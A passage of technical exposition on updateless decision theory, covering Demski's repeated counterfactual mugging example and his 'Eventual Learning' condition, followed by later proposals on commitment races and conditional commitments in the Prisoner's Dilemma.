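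In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another \$100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought \$10,000 every week instead. An updateless agent pays forever. Demski suggests that an agent should eventually accept how the coin landed, and describes a condition he calls Eventual Learning. The agent acts as an updateless agent would, but gradually updates its prior on older observations.

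For example, an agent whose prior is always ten weeks out of date would pay for the first ten weeks and then stop. It would lose \$1,000 after tails, but before the toss this policy is worth $10\times4{,}950=49{,}500$ dollars. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because the latest toss would always be too recent to be reflected in its prior. The ten-week delay plays a similar role to the gap between $f(n)$ and $n$, and Demski doesn't say how long the delay should be. He doesn't fully endorse the condition, and uses it mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad.

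Defenders of full updatelessness reply that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. If a designer were unsure which of two priors was right, and knew that one would lead to disaster, they would want the agent to find out which it was and change its prior.

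Later proposals haven't removed the trade-off. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that an agent could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution can keep the conflict from escalating into disaster if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly.

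*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers commitments that depend on the other side's commitments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, an agent could commit to cooperating if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. Neither then has to guess what the other will do or race to act first. The agenda warns that binding commitments could also lock both sides into incompatible demands. Even the conditional strategy works only if each agent recognises the other's commitment as the same as its own, so two agents that worded the condition differently might both defect.
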